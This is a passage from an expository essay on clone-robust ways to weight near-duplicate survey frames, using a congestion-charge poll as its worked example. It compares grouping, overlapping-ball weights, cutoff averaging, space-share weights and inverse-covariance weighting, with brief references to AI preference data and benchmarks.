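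Asking the same people twice can also reveal when two frames get equal support from different people, which the totals alone would not show. Suppose 56% support the charge under both the traffic and the road-safety frames, but 35% of people change their answer between the two frames, compared with 23% when the traffic question is repeated. Commuters may be supporting the charge in one frame and parents in the other.

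### Chains of similar wordings

Any test that allows small differences can link two very different wordings through a chain of similar ones. Suppose the pollster treats wordings as copies if support for the charge differs by no more than 3 points. Someone writes five more questions that move gradually from the cost frame to the traffic frame, each with a little less about payment and a little more about shorter journeys. Support rises 3 points at a time, from 38% in the cost frame to 56% in the traffic frame. Each wording counts as a copy of the next, but the first and last are 18 points apart and give people different reasons.

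The pollster could cut the chain into two groups, but the result would depend on where the cut is made. The table shows the results of averaging the wordings within each group, then giving equal weight to each group and to the clean-air frame.

| How the pollster groups the seven wordings | Average support for the charge (%) |
|---|---|
| All together | 54.5 |
| The first alone, the other six together | 49.5 |
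| The first four, then the last three | 52.5 |
| The first six together, the last alone | 54.5 |
| All separate | 48.9 |

Whether the charge has a majority may depend on a boundary drawn between two wordings that hardly differ. Judging duplicates by the reasons they appeal to doesn't avoid this, because most of the wordings in the middle appeal to both cost and shorter journeys.

Exact duplicates can't form such a chain. If a first and second frame produce the same support for every policy, and so do the second and a third, then the first and third do too. Tideman's definition of clones is less strict. Suppose half the voters rank five candidates from A to E, the other half rank them from E to A, and everyone puts F last. Neighbouring letters from A to E are always ranked next to each other, so the five candidates form one set of clones, even though half the voters rank A first and the other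 half rank A fifth. This does little harm in an election, because independence of clones only requires that adding clones not affect whether one of them beats F. A pollster who merges frames replaces their separate results with an average, so it matters a great deal whether the ends of the chain belong together.

Tideman also objects to voting rules that find clones and remove the extra copies before picking a winner. Small changes in the votes can determine whether candidates count as clones, which leaves what he calls "ragged edges" between the cases in which different candidates win. The same problem occurs with frames. Under a 2-point limit, "a new tax on commuters" just qualifies as a copy of the cost frame. If the two share a third of the weight, support for the charge averages 51.7%. If one more respondent opposes the charge under the new wording, the gap exceeds 2 points, each frame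 gets a quarter of the weight, and support drops to 48%. The pollster could avoid this sudden drop by letting the combined weight of two frames fall gradually as they become more similar.

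## Weights that near-duplicates share

The simplest way to make near-duplicates share a weight is to group them, as with the chain of wordings, then give each group the same weight and split it equally among the group's members. In the city example, "a new tax on commuters" and "one more bill for getting to work" join the cost frame in one group. Average support for the congestion charge in this group is (38 + 36 + 37)/3 = 37%, so its overall average is (37 + 62 + 56)/3 = 51.7%. The parking levy gets 47.9%. With five equal weights, the levy led 46.6% to 45.8%, so grouping almost restores the charge's original lead of 52% to 48%.

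Researchers who work with long questionnaires sometimes do the same. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) tests how accurately language models reproduce people's answers to the World Values Survey, which asks many more questions on some subjects than on others. The paper averages accuracy within each of 11 subjects, then across subjects, so that those with the most questions don't dominate. Its main conclusions stay the same if every question gets equal weight, whereas in the city the winning measure depends on the weighting. The survey's questions also come grouped by subject, but a pollster with a list of frames has to create the groups.

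### Groups with sharp edges

Under the 2-point cutoff used earlier, sampling error alone can separate exact duplicates. If the pollster asks 1,000 people under each of two frames with true support of 38%, the difference between the results has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The results for duplicates would therefore differ by more than 2 points in more than one poll out of three, and the copy would get its own full share of the weight. A wider cutoff would group more duplicates together, but also more frames that are distinct.

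Clone-proof voting rules have a similar weakness. According to *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026), none of the rules it examines protects against approximate clones when there are four or more candidates.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, also consider grouping, but they want weights that change smoothly, and groups with sharp edges may not provide them. They start from a measure of distance between items and look for a rule that gives the items in any list weights that add up to one. With frames as the items, the rule must meet five requirements.

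- Positivity: every frame gets some weight.
- Symmetry: if swapping some frames leaves all the distances unchanged, those frames have equal weights.
- Clone fairness: two frames that are very close together get nearly the same weight.
- Continuity: moving the frames slightly changes each weight only slightly.
- Locality: adding a near-copy hardly changes the weight of any frame that is more than a set distance away.

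Equal weights meet the first four conditions but fail locality, because adding a copy of the cost frame reduces the weight of the clean-air and traffic frames, however different they are from it. This version of symmetry is weaker than Milnor's, which made all frames interchangeable, so the impossibility results don't rule out a solution.

### Sharing votes between overlapping balls

Berriaud and Wattenhofer's solution works like an election in which the voters are points in space. We draw a ball of radius r around each frame. Every point inside at least one ball has one vote, which it splits equally between the frames whose balls contain it. A frame's weight is its share of all the votes:

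w(x) = (1/V) ∫ 1/n(z) dz

Here the integral runs over the ball around frame x, n(z) is the number of balls that contain the point z, and V is the total volume that the balls cover. A near-copy has almost the same ball as the original, so it covers few new points and mostly splits the weight from points the original already covered.

Suppose the frames lie on a line, with the cost frame at 0, "a new tax on commuters" at 0.2, the clean-air frame at 5 and the traffic frame at 10, and let r be 1. A ball on a line is an interval, so the cost frame's ball runs from −1 to 1 and the tax frame's from −0.8 to 1.2. Their overlap has length 1.8, which is split equally between them, and each also covers a length of 0.2 that the other doesn't, so each gets 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The clean-air and traffic intervals don't overlap with any others, so each gets its full length of 2. The total is 6.2, so the weights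 are about 0.177 for each cost wording and 0.323 for each of the other two frames. The charge then averages 51.2% and the levy 47.7%, compared with 48% and 47% under equal weights.

The next table keeps support under the tax wording at 36% and moves it further from the cost frame.

| Distance between the two cost wordings | Their combined weight (%) | Congestion charge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 51.7 |
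| 0.2 | 35.5 | 51.2 |
| 0.5 | 38.5 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 42.9 | 49.6 |
| 1.5 | 46.7 | 48.7 |
| 2 or more | 50 | 48.0 |

The charge still loses its majority at some point, when the distance passes about 0.77, but its support never drops suddenly.

Further copies between 0 and 0.2 would not change the combined weight of the cost wordings, because that range is already covered. If the opponent adds "one more bill for getting to work" at 0.1, the charge stays at 51.2%. Under equal weights, the same addition lowered it from 48% to 45.8%.

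Exact duplicates can still have an effect if another frame's ball overlaps with theirs. Suppose the traffic frame is at 6 instead of 10, so that its ball overlaps with the clean-air frame's. With the three original frames, the cost frame gets 40% of the weight and the other two get 30% each, and the charge averages 50.6%. An exact duplicate of the clean-air frame raises this average to 50.8%, because the traffic frame now shares the points in the overlap with two frames instead of one. Even with unlimited duplicates, the average could not rise above 51.2%, and the cost frame would keep its 40%. The ball rule therefore doesn't fully satisfy duplication invariance, but it confines the effect of exact duplicates to nearby frames.

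### Stable totals or fair shares

Berriaud and Wattenhofer consider a stronger requirement, class continuity, that would have prevented this. It requires the combined weight of each frame and its copies to barely change when we add near-copies to a list. They reject it because, together with symmetry, it conflicts with clone fairness.

Their example translates into a list with one clean-air frame and three very similar cost wordings. In one arrangement, two of the cost wordings are much closer to each other than to the third. We can treat those two as copies of a single wording, which leaves two cost wordings. These are also near-copies of each other, so they should share the 1/2 weight that a single cost frame would have. By symmetry, the third wording gets 1/4 and the closer two share the other 1/4, or about 1/8 each.

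In the other arrangement, the three cost wordings form an equilateral triangle, and each is the same distance from the clean-air frame. Symmetry requires the three wordings to have equal weights, about 1/6 each.

If all three wordings are close enough together, a tiny movement turns one arrangement into the other but changes the third wording's weight from 1/4 to 1/6. In the first arrangement, the third wording also has twice the weight of two wordings that are almost identical to it, which clone fairness forbids. Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep clone fairness and replace class continuity with locality, which allows weights near a new copy to change as long as distant frames are unaffected.

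A pollster might reasonably prefer to keep class continuity. If the third wording has 38% support and the other two have 36% and 37%, using weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 instead of three weights of 1/6 changes the charge's average by about an eighth of a point, whereas adding the tax wording under equal weights lowers it by 4 points. Fairness between copies matters much more when the distance measure places two frames close together but people answer them very differently, as with "forbid" and "not allow".

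### Using distances alone

The ball rule depends on volume, so it works poorly when each frame has many recorded features. Suppose the pollster records 99 more features that are the same in all four frames. The distances stay the same, but the balls now have 100 dimensions, where even balls with nearby centres overlap much less. The balls around the two cost wordings now share only about 31% of their volume instead of 90%. Together, these wordings get 46% of the weight, and the charge drops to 48.9%. A larger radius would correct this, but the right radius would then depend on how many irrelevant features the pollster had recorded.

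The ball rule also needs ordinary straight-line distance. If a pollster instead measures distance by adding up the differences in support across policies, the rule can break symmetry by giving different weights to two frames in equivalent positions.

In *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) avoid both problems with a method that uses only the distances between items. They argue that no cutoff can reliably separate copies from independent messages, now that generative AI can easily produce anything from close paraphrases to loosely related arguments. Their method therefore averages over many cutoffs.

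1. Pick a cutoff and link every pair of frames whose distance is no greater than the cutoff.
2. Put frames that have exactly the same links into one class, counting each frame as linked to itself. Give every class the same weight and split it equally within the class.
3. Repeat this for every cutoff from zero up to a maximum, α, and average the resulting weights.

Step 2 is the simplest way to weight the linked frames, but others would also work. However, if the links divide the frames into separate groups, with every member of a group linked to every other, Berriaud and colleagues prove that symmetry and their version of locality require each group to get the same weight, split equally among its members. The pollster's simple grouping is therefore right whenever the groups are clear.

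On the line, let α be 1 and let every cutoff count equally. Below 0.2 the two cost wordings have no link, so all four frames get a quarter each. From 0.2 upwards, the two wordings share a third. The first case covers a fifth of the range and the second covers the rest, so together the two wordings get

0.2 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 36.7%

The charge averages 50.9% and the levy 47.7%, close to the results of the ball rule.

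### A limit on what copying can achieve

Berriaud and colleagues designed their method for online news feeds, in which a post's weight is its chance of appearing. They prove a limit on the total weight a campaign can gain by adding variants of one post. With the simple class weights, and every cutoff counting equally, the limit is

N + 2m²ρ/α

where m is the number of original posts, ρ is the greatest distance between a variant and the post it promotes, and N is the combined weight, before the campaign, of that post and any others within α of it. The number of variants doesn't appear, so a campaign can't raise the limit by posting more often, only by spreading its variants further apart.

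However, the limit this formula gives can be far too high to be useful. For the three original frames on the line and copies within 0.2 of the cost frame, it is 1/3 + 2 × 9 × 0.2 = 3.93, but no weight can exceed 1. The limit falls below 1 only if the copies are within about 0.037 of the cost frame.

Calculating the weights directly gives a more useful limit. If an opponent adds unlimited wordings between 0 and 0.2, the cost wordings can take almost all the weight at cutoffs below 0.2 but must share a third of it at higher cutoffs, so their total is at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 46.7%. Under equal weights, it would approach 100%. Support for the charge averages 37% under the cost wordings, so its overall support would drop to about 48.7%, losing its majority but staying ahead of the levy. Raising α to 4 would keep the cost wordings' share below 36.7% and preserve the majority.

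Berriaud and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial feed of 26 posts, to which an attacker adds 20 variants of one post. With equal weights the campaign gets almost half the feed, but under their rule its share is comparable to that of a few independent posts. The feed also includes six similar posts from independent users, and the rule reduces their weight too. They accept that any protection of this kind will reduce the weight of genuine agreement if the distance measure doesn't distinguish it from a coordinated campaign.

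This is a serious problem for posts, because each of the six users could complain that their post now counts for less. It is less serious for frames, which have no claim to a vote. It becomes serious again if a pollster uses the method to remove coordinated copies from a corpus before calculating frequency weights. Twenty residents' associations that had independently raised the cost argument might then count for little more than one.

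A pollster who used shared weights would also have to explain them to people whose frame had lost influence. For the ball rule, Berriaud and colleagues suggest splitting each item's weight into a shared part and an exclusive part. Of the cost frame's 17.7% weight, 14.5% comes from its overlap with the tax wording, which would gain that share if voters in the overlap could no longer choose the cost frame. The other 3.2% comes from points that only the cost frame reaches. If the pollster deleted the tax wording, the cost frame would recover a further 14.5 percentage points from the overlap. All the weights would then rise slightly, returning the cost frame to a third, because the points that only the tax wording reached would drop out.

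### Preference data for AI models

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) addresses near-copies in data used to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a program uses their choices to learn a reward function, which scores how good an answer is. The standard method ranks answers by how often they win on average, much as the Borda rule does, so near-copies of an answer can change how the other answers rank. These are copies of options, as in Tideman's elections, rather than of frames, but the proposed weights work for any items with distances between them.

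Each answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In one example, the space is a square with sides of length 1 and answers at three of its corners. The answer in the top right corner has a weight of 0.375. If we add a near-copy 0.1 to its left, the two have a combined weight of 0.42, so the other answers lose very little. But the near-copy's weight is 0.395, and the original's falls to 0.025.

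Procaccia and colleagues prove that these weights make the learned scores robust to near-copies, provided people's preferences don't change abruptly between similar answers and there is enough data on every pair. They also tested the weights on descriptions of Paris, with a language model simulating people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art under the standard method, but hardly changed the scores under the new weights. They note that this is a single constructed case and doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

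Berriaud and Wattenhofer object that these weights are discontinuous and can differ greatly between items that are close together. For example, if possible frames on the city's line run from −1 to 11, the cost frame, at 0, is the closest frame for everything from −1 to 2.5, so its weight is 29.2%. If we add a copy immediately to its right, the copy becomes the closest frame for everything on that side, so it gets 20.8% and the original keeps 8.3%. If the copy is immediately to the left instead, the weights are swapped.

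Which wording gets which weight matters little when the two have almost the same support. Swapping the weights of two wordings with 38% and 36% support would change the average by only a quarter of a point. With a gap of 23 points, as between "forbid" and "not allow", it would change by almost 3. The combined weight is very stable and returns to exactly 29.2% as the copy approaches the original. Exact duplicates also take no weight from neighbouring frames, whereas under the ball rule they can. Procaccia and colleagues' weights therefore keep the totals steady, which matters most in an average.

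A bigger difficulty for a pollster is that the weights depend on where the space of possible frames ends, and it is hard to say where that is for descriptions of a congestion charge. If the space ran from −1 to 20 instead of from −1 to 11, the traffic frame's weight would rise from 29% to 60%, even though the listed frames and the distances between them would be the same.

### Correlated measurements

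Statisticians have an older way to combine measurements that overlap. Suppose several instruments measure the same quantity, each with some error, and the errors of two of them tend to go in the same direction. The weighted average with the least error then uses inverse-covariance weights:

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the errors, and 1 is a column of ones. In words: invert the table, add up each row, and divide by the total.

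Suppose the errors of two frames have a correlation of 0.9, a third frame's errors are independent of theirs, and all three have a variance of 1. The average of the first two has a variance of (1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.95, so the pair is only slightly more informative than one frame. The best weights are proportional to 1/0.95 for the pair and 1 for the third frame. The pair therefore gets 51% of the weight, instead of the 67% it would get if all three frames were weighted equally. As the correlation approaches 1, the pair's share approaches 50%.

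In the city example, the two cost wordings are independent of both the clean-air and traffic frames, so together they would get 34.5% of the weight. The table compares this share with the results of the other rules after the pollster adds "a new tax on commuters".

| Rule | Combined weight of the two cost wordings (%) | Congestion charge (%) | Parking levy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50 | 48.0 | 47.0 |
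| One weight per group | 33.3 | 51.7 | 47.8 |
| Overlapping balls, r = 1 | 35.5 | 51.2 | 47.7 |
| Cutoffs from 0 to 1 | 36.7 | 50.9 | 47.7 |
| Share of the space from −1 to 11 | 30.0 | 52.6 | 48.0 |
| Inverse covariance, correlation 0.9 | 34.5 | 51.4 | 47.8 |

Inverse-covariance weighting gives results similar to those of the other rules, but unlike them it rests on the assumption that every frame measures one underlying attitude and that any difference between frames is error. The true level of support for the charge is then a single number, and 38%, 62% and 56% are imperfect measurements of it. Bartels denies that such a number exists. If Naik and Reck are right that one frame reveals what people want, each frame's weight should depend on how likely it is to be that frame, not on how closely its errors follow those of other frames.

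The correlations are also hard to estimate. When separate random groups answer under each frame, their sampling errors are independent, so the pollster has to look at how the frames' results vary together across many policies. But popular policies tend to do well under every frame, which would make even unrelated frames look correlated. To isolate the frames' errors, the pollster would have to subtract each policy's true support, which is the number the average is supposed to estimate.

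Some of the weights can be negative. Suppose that the tax wording's errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, while their correlation with the cost frame's errors is still 0.9. If the list also includes a third, independent frame, the weights are 65% for the cost frame, −14% for the tax wording and 49% for the third frame. A negative weight can be sensible for instruments, because one instrument's reading helps to correct another's error. In a measure of public support, however, the charge would score lower the more people backed it under the tax wording.

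### Choosing the distance and the radius

None of these methods was designed for survey frames. Berriaud and Wattenhofer designed theirs for benchmarks, which are collections of tests used to compare AI models, although they also mention questionnaires that advise people how to vote. They assume the user already has a suitable measure of distance. Berriaud and colleagues also leave the choice of measure open, but say it should be transparent and agreed upon because it determines what counts as a duplicate.

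Even when the distances are settled, the radius can determine whether the charge has a majority. The ball rule gives these results for the four frames on the line.

| Radius | Combined weight of the two cost wordings (%) | Congestion charge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 48.0 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 50.8 |
| 1 | 35.5 | 51.2 |
| 3 | 36.0 | 50.9 |
| 10 | 44.7 | 48.8 |

The rule gives nearly equal weights when the radius is very small, because no balls overlap, and when it is very large, because all the balls overlap almost completely. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that a pollster can average over several radii instead of choosing one, but someone must then decide how much each radius counts.

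The radius matters less here than the number of copies did under equal weights, because any value from 0.5 to 3 gives a similar answer. This is partly because the other frames in the example are so far from the cost frame. Suppose instead that the pollster defines distance as the difference in support for the two measures, in percentage points. The clean-air and traffic frames are then 6.1 points apart, and the traffic and cost frames are 18.4 apart. If the pollster averages over every cutoff up to 18 points, the clean-air and traffic frames share a weight at two thirds of the cutoffs. The charge then averages 49.7% and loses its majority, although nobody has added a frame to the original three. An opponent of the charge who couldn't persuade the pollster to merge the two frames could get a similar result by arguing for a larger maximum cutoff.

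An opponent could also spread copies out. When r is 1, the balls around cost wordings at −2, 0 and 2 on the line don't overlap, so these wordings together get 60% of the weight, and support for the charge drops to 45.8% again. Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may place variants just out of range. They reply that if messages reinforce a claim less the further they are from it, the defender can choose the widest spread worth guarding against. That may help with a news feed, but a frame on a pollster's list gets weight even if it persuades nobody.

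How easily an opponent can do this depends on what the distance measures. If it measures differences in wording, software can produce distant paraphrases of one argument in seconds. If it measures differences in people's answers, the opponent has to test wordings on people to find ones that draw different answers. If it measures differences in the reasons that frames give, the opponent has to find new reasons, and a new reason arguably deserves its own weight. This is another point in favour of judging frames by their reasons.

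Frames that matter to a small group are the most likely to lose weight by mistake. Suppose 5% of residents have a disability that makes public transport hard to use, and a frame about access cuts their support for the charge from 80% to 20%. If it changes nobody else's answer, total support changes by only 3 points, so a distance based on total support would make the access frame look like a near-copy of whichever frame it modifies. Letting the weights change smoothly would not help, because the distance would still be misleading. The pollster could instead compare answers within each group of residents, which would put the two frames 60 points apart among those most affected. With 1,000 people answering under each frame, about 50 would belong to this group, which is enough to detect a 60-point difference but not a 10-point difference.
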